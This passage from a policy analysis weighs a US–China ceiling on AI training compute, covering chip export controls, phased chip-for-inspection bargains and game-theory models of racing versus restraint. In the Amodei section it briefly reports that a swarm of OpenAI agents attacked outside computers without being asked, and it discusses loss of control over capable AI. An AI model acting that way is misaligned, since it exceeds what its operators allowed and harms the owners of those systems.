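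There is good evidence that the shortage hurts Chinese companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on chips. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe difficulty.

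It is less clear that the shortage influences the Chinese government, which would have to sign any agreement. Chinese companies wanted 2 million H200s, but the government held them back. It may prefer a shortage to depending on a supplier whose own government blocked sales of one chip in April and allowed them again in July. If so, the threat of further restrictions may influence Chinese executives much more than Chinese leaders.

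China has not yet faced the full shortage that the controls were meant to create. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips supply just over half of its compute. If the November rule ended all foreign renting and nothing replaced it, China's stock would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, and the American advantage would rise from 5:1 to nearly 8:1. That would test the leverage argument properly, but it probably won't happen in full, since McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries such as Nepal and Bhutan.

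China also has leverage. It restricts exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles, drones and many other products, and American data centres depend on Chinese components. Chan told NDTV that Washington now has to be careful. When the United States allowed H20 chip sales to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

### The containment reading and China's own chips

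Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Beijing's view of the difficulty in KMUW's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chinese officials could reasonably see a ceiling and the export controls as one policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by managing access to chips. Proposals for a training ceiling start from the same idea. Too much pressure could lead to war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could.

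Recent events test both arguments only weakly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the November rule for months and got it hours before leaving for Shenzhen, where AI safety was on the agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). China did not respond by refusing to talk. But the talks had produced little by then, and the earlier sales of H20s and H200s had not led China to offer limits on training, though the United States doesn't seem to have asked for any.

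The rule may not have been much of a bargaining move. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* attributes it largely to public outcry over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China.

Whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry depends on whether progress is measured by effort or output. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic's *2028* replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years earlier, and that restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have kept output low. It cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

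These claims are compatible because the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips while making those chips harder to produce. McGuire says China illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC, so even some of the chips that count as Chinese are partly foreign. For now, the controls seem to have reduced China's total compute. They will lose their value as leverage if China's industry learns to work without foreign machines, so the United States would get the most in return for relaxing them before that happens.

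The shortage may also give the Chinese state more influence over AI companies' decisions. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that companies short of resources depend more on the state and so follow its priorities more closely. That makes them more useful to Beijing in a race, and it could also help Beijing enforce a ceiling on them if China agreed to one.

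### Amodei's two essays and Anthropic's paper on 2028

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues for both slowing AI development and tightening chip controls. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. Amodei thinks giving researchers an extra year or two to work on safety before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

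The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, as Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law impedes this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

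Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the lowest, to a full pause. At the third level, the countries would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei's model for this limit is the SALT missile agreements. The newspaper's columnist, Aditya Sinha, objects that satellites could count missiles, but no instrument measures how fast AI is improving itself. A training ceiling would be easier to check because inspectors can at least count chips and hours.

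Amodei also wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation. Sinha sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, and notes that Amodei writes three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

The combination makes more sense if the United States slows down without China. Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead, and the AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. Anthropic's *2028* says that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for in September. If both countries obeyed a ceiling, however, the agreement would provide the time, and the United States would not need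 a longer lead to get it. The controls would then be insurance against cheating, but they might also keep China from signing in the first place.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, changes little of this. The third step is now to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomes a new US–Chinese hotline for AI incidents but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the highest of the four levels looks remote. Most of the essay is about American law, and it proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through these principles one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

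In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, criticises Amodei for rarely mentioning international coordination. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead could provide. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Much of the disagreement is about how hard the safety research will be. If it takes a year or two, a larger lead might provide enough time, but a decade would require China's consent.

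Anthropic has a commercial interest in these proposals. Chinese developers sell cheaper rivals to its Claude models, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may be easier for American companies to get. But its position also costs it some business. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said it refuses to serve any firm majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever the firm is. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its co-founder Jensen Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. These interests don't make either company's arguments wrong, but neither is a neutral judge of how well the controls work.

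*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that engagement with China on safety works best when the United States is far ahead. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also argues that a compute advantage compounds, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods.

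In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects seven of the paper's assumptions. Ding doubts that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, that armies and economies will adopt it quickly, and that China would be better at adopting it. Ding also questions how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, whether Beijing would get first access to a dangerous Chinese model, and the choice of only two possible futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. Finally, Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical model in which adding competitors can reduce the danger once capability is high.

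The timing matters most for the controls. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have given it a reason to hurry. If AI takes two years, that industry will come too late. A reader objected that Ding doesn't take the possibility of very rapid progress seriously, and Amodei's account of the summer strengthens that objection. But faster progress in the laboratory doesn't rebut Ding's research on how slowly armies and businesses adopted earlier technologies.

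In a footnote, Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments want the chips to help verify an agreement, but accepts that the controls might still be worth it. The warning applies directly to a ceiling because tracing and monitoring are easiest when most chips come from Nvidia and TSMC. Every Chinese company that switches to Huawei moves part of China's stock outside those two companies' records. Esposito and Sergi report that Chinese officials already distrust Nvidia's hardware because it may contain tracking features. Those officials might therefore also refuse monitoring built into American chips.

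### The H20 and rules written for training

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 export limit, which applied to chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The H20 scores 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's score. But the limit did not cover memory, and the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. As a result, the H20 is poor at training but good at inference.

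How well an H20 writes text compared with an H100 depends on how many users it serves at once. With one user, memory is the bottleneck, and the H20 is about 20% faster. With a hundred users and the 37-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the H20 manages a little under half the H100's output. For writing text, China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s with one user per chip and perhaps 670,000 with a hundred, far more than the 224,000 they contribute to ChinaTalk's total. Long conversations would favour the H20 further, because they take up memory.

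The H20 was controversial because reasoning models had made inference much more important by 2025 than it was when officials wrote the first rules. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed, but it reversed the policy three months later.

Under a training ceiling, chips like the H20 would be easier to sell because they are weak at training. Half a million H200s, running at the example's 40% utilisation, could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 58 days, while the same number of H20s would need about 13 months. The United States could therefore give China a lot of inference capacity without adding much to its ability to break out. But it would give up part of its own advantage in inference, and China could use the chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The offer would also be worth less than in 2025.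 Chinese chips have largely caught up with the H20, according to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026), though Chinese companies still can't make enough of them.

### Trading chips for limits

The United States has relaxed its controls on two chips in exchange for money and better trade relations, without obtaining any limit on AI. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said officials were treating the sales more as commercial transactions than as matters of national security. China may reasonably conclude that it can get chips without accepting inspectors. To use the controls as leverage for a ceiling, Washington would have to stop granting exemptions in exchange for other things.

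What it offered should depend on what it could take back if the agreement failed.

| What the United States could allow | If the agreement failed |
|---|---|
| Renting chips in American or allied data centres | Access could end within days |
| Buying inference chips | China would keep them, but they would add little to training |
| Buying training chips | China would keep them and could train with them for years |
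| Buying high-bandwidth memory | Huawei would keep whatever it had already fitted or stored |
| Buying chipmaking machines | The machines would go on making chips, at least until they needed foreign parts |

China would probably value these in roughly the reverse order. According to Transformer, it was reportedly already asking the United States in 2025 to ease export controls on advanced memory, which would let its own industry make more AI chips. Rented chips are the safest offer for Washington and the least attractive to Beijing, because the United States could cut them off in a dispute over something else. That makes the gap in the controls that lets Chinese companies rent chips in Northern Virginia useful to Washington. American officials could monitor and disconnect those chips, and might do better to trade the access for concessions than to end it.

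China's side of the trade is also partly irreversible. It could restart large training runs the day after an agreement collapsed, but it could not make the United States forget where its chips were. A workable order would keep the permanent steps small and late:

1. Both countries declare their largest data centres and admit inspectors, and the United States promises not to punish the suppliers of any smuggled chips that China reports.
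2. Chinese companies may rent a fixed amount of monitored compute.
3. After inspectors have worked for six months without obstruction, the United States licenses inference chips in quarterly batches. They confirm where each batch went before the next one leaves.
4. Training chips follow on the same terms, and memory and chipmaking machines come last, if at all.

Selling chips in batches limits how much China could gain by cheating. Suppose the United States sold 2 million H200s in eight batches of 250,000, and took six months to discover a violation. China would gain at most two batches, or 500,000 chips, in addition to those it already had. That would still be enough for the 58-day run, which is a good reason to put training chips near the end.

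Beijing would worry about moving first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium and filled a reactor core with concrete before the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions within months, but Iran had already given up the uranium and the core. China is far stronger than Iran was and would probably insist that both sides act at the same time.

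China would also doubt that an American president could keep the bargain. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to block a chip licence and would forbid sales of anything faster than the H200. GZERO expects Congress to add more controls to the annual defence bill, and the chip debate to last into the 2028 presidential election. A treaty or a law could make the promise harder to break, but either would need votes from members of Congress who want tighter controls. China's best safeguard may be its rare earths. If it relaxed its restrictions on exporting them in stages as the chips arrived, it could stop rare earth shipments as quickly as the United States could stop chip shipments.

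## When both countries would prefer a ceiling to a race

A government comparing a ceiling with a race has to judge how much it would gain by winning, how likely it is to win, and how likely the race is to end in a catastrophe that hurts both countries, such as loss of control over a very capable AI system. Researchers have modelled this choice with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Nobody has measured the quantities that go into these models, so researchers can't use the models to determine whether the United States or China would accept a ceiling. The models are more useful for working out which beliefs would have to change for a government to accept one.

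### A worked example

Suppose each country values a safe win at 100 and a safe loss at 0. A shared ceiling is a draw, worth 50 to each, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If p is a country's chance of winning and q the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, a race is worth

**100 × p × (1 − q) − 100 × q**

If the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise the leader has a 75% chance of winning and the follower 25%, the race is worth 57.5 to the leader and 12.5 to the follower. The leader would rather race, while the follower would much rather have the ceiling.

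Either country could also race while the other kept to the ceiling. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if it raced alone, and the follower 60%. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower keeps to the ceiling | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps to the ceiling | 50, 50 | 26, 44 |
| Leader races | 75.5, −5.5 | 57.5, 12.5 |

The leader does better by racing, whatever the follower does. The follower would keep to the ceiling if the leader did, but it can see that the leader will race, so it races too.

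The leader starts to prefer a ceiling for both countries when a race is worth less than 50 to it, which happens at

**q = (75 − 50) / (75 + 100) = 14.3%**

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 5%. If the leader had a 90% chance of winning, it would rise to 21%. A ceiling could also let the leader keep some of its advantage, for example in inference. If the ceiling were then worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower, the leader would accept it at a risk of 9%, and the follower would still get more than three times what it could expect from a race at 10% risk.

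A country can prefer a shared ceiling to a race and still be tempted to break it. At a risk of 15%, the leader would rather have both countries keep to the ceiling than both race, but it would do better still by racing while the follower kept to it. The leader loses that temptation only when the risk reaches 23%, while the follower loses it at 6%.

| Perceived risk of catastrophe | Leader | Follower |
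|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Prefers a race | Wants a ceiling but would break it |
| 6% to 14% | Prefers a race | Would keep to a ceiling if the leader did |
| 14% to 23% | Wants a ceiling but would break it | Would keep to a ceiling if the leader did |
| Above 23% | Would keep to a ceiling if the follower did | Would keep to a ceiling if the leader did |

### Caring about position

So far each country has cared only about its own payoff. Governments also care about how they compare with a rival, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. A simple way to include this concern is to subtract a fraction k of the rival's payoff from a country's own.

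With k at one half, the leader accepts a ceiling only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 33%, compared with 14% before. With k at 1, it never accepts, because a catastrophe that hurts both countries equally leaves its relative position unchanged. Rivalry makes the follower even keener on a ceiling, since a draw is much better for its position than a probable defeat. But it also tempts the follower to break the ceiling until the risk reaches 17%, up from 6%.

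*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two rival states developing a risky technology. Each state can deploy the technology early, in a powerful but dangerous form, or wait until it understands the technology better. In this model, more hostility never reduces the danger. If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, the follower cuts corners because that is its only real chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If hostility is moderate or the follower is far behind, the follower holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up.

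On this model, letting China catch up, a common American objection to a ceiling, could have a benefit. If relations were bad enough, China would have less reason to gamble on unsafe systems once it had caught up. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety progress can backfire, because states respond to a safer technology by deploying more powerful versions of it. This happens mainly when hostility is low and the technology is still quite dangerous.

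### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A treaty therefore has to overcome the temptation to cheat. In a trust dilemma, each country would restrain itself if it were sure the other would, and races only because it fears the other will. A treaty may then only need to reassure each country that the other will comply.

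The same two countries can be in either situation, depending on the risk they perceive. Suppose two equal countries have the payoffs from the worked example, and one racing alone would win 80% of the time. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 62 and a shared ceiling 50, so both are tempted to cheat. At 25%, racing alone is worth 35, less than the ceiling, so neither has a reason to race unless it expects the other to.

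Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for the change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their RAND model, two identical countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives A and the other B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

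**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 20%, it comes to 24. If each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, a 12% chance of one would be enough to remove the incentive to accelerate alone.

Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when that chance is low, because each country expects ordinary returns from AI for a long time and could lose them if the other retaliated. A ceiling that delayed AGI would therefore help to sustain itself, provided that going slowly together was also better for both countries in the meantime than racing. They also note a standard result that is a reason not to give a ceiling a fixed expiry date. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round,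 each side plans to cheat at the end, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Supporters of a race often assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating:

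- A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished.
- A decisive lead is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when developers would find it hardest to keep control.
- The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises similar doubts about the best-known case for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in his 2024 essays. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also create a dictatorship in the United States. He also seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war.

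If a race is this dangerous even for the winner, then two rational governments face a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text and would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

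That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. In the worked example, at a 25% risk of catastrophe, the follower should keep to a ceiling if it is at least 33% sure that the leader will, while the leader must be at least 88% sure that the follower will. At a 40% risk, the leader needs to be only 39% sure. Unless American officials came to fear a catastrophe much more, inspections in China would have to be much more convincing than inspections in the United States.

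Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could take extinction seriously and still race. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race. If inspections reduced the 20% chance to 5%, it would hold back for the same reason.

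The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring large benefits but no decisive advantage, and who may therefore see less danger in racing and still want to win. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general lead in technology, and they don't argue that the broader aim is self-defeating. They also doubt that governments could control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their case therefore fits a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP better than one of 10²⁴, which would restrict many ordinary commercial models.

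### Sharing technology with the follower

The leader might also persuade the follower to stop by offering it something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a bargain between two states. In each period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs money.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be the one that produces "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains permanently, and the other loses permanently.
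4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the bargain ends permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the follower gets a growing stock of technology without doing research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

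The bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, it works only when the follower is two discoveries behind. At one, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader refuses because the follower is no longer much of a threat. This "Goldilocks" result appears when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable and winning matters a lot. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap works.

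High stakes encourage the leader to share because they make it afraid of a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in the same case, the leader won't share, whatever the size of its lead.

Sharing technology can also be more credible than paying the follower to stop. If the leader makes regular payments, the follower falls behind until it can no longer race, and the leader can then stop paying. The follower can foresee this and would rejoin the race while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it has no reason to start paying. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, which gives the leader a reason to keep it.

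Payment still works in some versions of the model, including a few where sharing technology does not. A ceiling that limited both countries would make the gap between them grow more slowly, so payments might last longer than they do in the model. Giving China access to American AI systems without the methods behind them would be more like payment than like sharing technology, because the United States could withdraw access once China had fallen behind.

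Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect inspections. It can hold when the leader can't see whether the follower is secretly doing research, if accidents would do serious harm or transformative AI is a long way off. It can also hold when the follower can't see the leader's discoveries and expects a delivery on a fixed schedule. But if the leader is unlucky and loses its lead, it has nothing to deliver, and the follower can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating.

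*The IAEA Solution* models a one-sided ceiling, in which the follower stops and the leader carries on until it wins, so China would have to accept that the United States would build transformative AI first. The gap in the model is counted in discoveries, so the four to eight months between American and Chinese AI models can't be converted into its units. Only the direction of the result carries over. A wider gap makes the follower keener on a bargain and the leader less keen, as with China's chip shortage. Stafford and Trager marked the draft as preliminary, and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists no journal on its page for the paper.

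### Four outcomes in the KU Leuven model

Pausing can serve a country's own interests, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to show. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes no risk. A racer gains speed by neglecting safety. The result depends on four quantities:

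- **The capability gap**, which sets the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice.
- **The winner's advantage, W**, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of a catastrophe, C**, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty**, meaning how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

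Roussel and colleagues compare what each country gets from pausing and from racing, and find four possible outcomes. In *Safe Harmony*, both countries pause because they greatly fear a catastrophe. In *Preemption*, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In *Trust*, a trust dilemma, both would pause if they could rely on each other. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is what many American opponents of a pause expect.

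Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. With low uncertainty, the paper's formulas reduce to simple conditions. If the leader is pausing, the follower will also pause when

**C ≥ 5.18 × W × P − 1**

and if the follower is pausing, the leader will also pause when

**C ≥ 5.18 × W × (1 − P) − 1**

With W at 1 and P at 73%, the follower pauses if a catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, and the leader pauses if it is at least 0.4 times as bad. Combining these thresholds with the paper's conditions for pausing against a racing rival gives the severity of catastrophe at which each outcome occurs.

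| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion appears only when the leader is well ahead. At that point the leader has little to gain from taking risks, while the follower can win only by taking them. A smaller prize makes a shared pause easier. With W at 0.7 and the leader's chance of winning at 73%, the follower will join a pause once C reaches 1.7, but if the winner takes everything, C must reach 2.8.

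In this model the leader is more willing to pause than the follower, the reverse of the worked example. This is because Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause by both countries removes the danger without changing the leader's chance of eventually winning. The leader gives up nothing, while the follower gives up a chance to overtake. In the worked example, the ceiling turns a probable American win into a draw. A ceiling that preserved the American lead would therefore appeal to the United States and be hard to sell to China, and the reverse would hold for a ceiling that let China catch up.

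The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers and is very uncertain. It is also odd to assume that a pause removes all danger when somebody still builds superintelligence eventually. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, government summits and opinion polls to argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe has been rising. But the polls are American, and in their model the follower is usually the one that still needs persuading. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, accepts that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides.

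### Pausing from behind

The country that is behind might benefit from pausing first. It gives up little because its chance of winning is small, and its pause removes the leader's fear of being overtaken.

Suppose both countries are racing in the worked example, where the risk of catastrophe is 25%, and one considers stopping in the hope that the other will stop too. The follower gains on average by stopping if the chance that the leader will also stop is above 21%. For the leader to gain, the chance that the follower will also stop must be above 58%, because the leader has more to lose if its rival keeps racing.

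In the KU Leuven model, the two countries choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other by choosing first. But one can use its formulas to work out what would happen if the follower chose first. With P at 73%, W at 1 and a catastrophe as bad as winning is good, countries that choose at the same time race, and the follower's expected payoff is 0.08. With the same values, if the follower first commits to a pause, the leader does better by pausing too, because it expects 0.73 from pausing and 0.65 from racing. The follower then gets 0.27, more than three times its payoff from the race.

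However, the follower has to be unable to cheat. Once the leader has paused, the follower could get 0.44 by secretly racing, and the leader knows that. China could therefore benefit from accepting foreign inspectors, because without them the United States would have no reason to believe that China had paused.

The strategy fails if the leader is racing because it wants to win. In the worked example at a 10% risk, the leader would respond to a Chinese pause by racing alone, and China would be worse off than before. A follower that stops without getting anything in return may also lose the threat that would have made the leader bargain, as Stafford and Trager's model suggests. China could limit its losses by pausing for a few months and keeping its clusters ready, but a pause that is easy to reverse is less reassuring.

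### What depends on the assumptions

The models agree most clearly that fear of a shared catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, reaches a similar result from a more pessimistic starting point. In its first version of the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they include a large shared loss that restraint avoids. They show what governments would do if they believed in that loss.

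Researchers agree less about what happens when winning matters more. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, a bigger prize encourages racing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares technology only when the stakes are high, and Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive prize would make a race too dangerous to enter. A bigger prize seems to reduce racing only if it also makes the leader more afraid of a race.

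Abraham and colleagues also disagree with Root about the effect of repeated dealings. In their model, repeated dealings can support cooperation if AGI is far enough away, whereas Root finds that they increase the pressure to compete. If AGI is only a few years away, the two countries have little time to build trust by watching each other comply.

### What two unified states leave out

All of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. In the United States, private companies choose how fast to develop AI, and they race against each other as well as against China. A company collects much of the profit from moving fast but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It could therefore want to keep racing at a level of risk that would make the country as a whole prefer a ceiling.

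Leaders also compete for power within their own countries. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years, so it may reject a policy whose benefits come later. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a harm to the country, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit.

The two countries may also disagree about the risk. In the worked example, if American officials put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Chinese officials put it at 2%, both countries would want a ceiling and be tempted to break it. Each would also have to guess what the other believed. A government could pretend to be less worried than it was to get a better deal, or exaggerate its fears to slow its rival.

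China might not see itself as being in a race to superintelligence. A comment under *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that the race is mainly an American idea, and that China cares more about spreading cheap models and putting AI into its factories. If that is right, China would value winning much less than these models of the race assume. It would lose little by accepting a ceiling on training, but would also have less reason to make concessions to get one.

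Roussel and colleagues also leave out other countries, though they expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They assume that the race ends once someone builds superintelligence. In practice, the loser might still build its own, possibly with less care, so a safe American win would not remove the danger from a Chinese project that was still running.

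## What the two governments have said and done

The game-theory models depend on how much each government wants to win and how much it fears a catastrophe. Neither government has published its position on these or proposed a training ceiling, so the best evidence is what they have done, especially when it required a sacrifice. Remarks to reporters are weaker evidence, because American officials like to call the US lead enormous and Chinese officials may benefit from making China seem further behind than it is.

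### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The two governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and sent delegations to Geneva the following year. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Americans wanted to discuss AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

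Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, because in 2022 Sullivan had made it an official aim to keep as large a lead as possible. Chinese officials would view a training ceiling proposed by Washington with the same suspicion, even if it applied equally to both countries.

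Sullivan thinks Chinese officials were also less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is so uninterested. He says Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading Chinese developers openly complain about their lack of compute.

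If Sullivan is right, China would give up little by accepting a ceiling but would not offer much to get one. China has much more to gain from a ceiling if Remler is right, and good reason to hide that while bargaining. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing argues that it is behind and wins easier terms, as Washington now believes happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

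In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement quoted in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a report in the Slovak newspaper Pravda. The agreement probably required very little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest for more than a year.

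### What the presidents agreed in 2026

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. That ability alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, and they discussed an emergency channel before President Trump flew to Beijing in May. The two presidents met twice more by the end of November.

| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What they left open |
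|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI between the governments | What it would discuss |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another round of the dialogue in November, and a channel for AI incidents | When the channel would open and what it was for |
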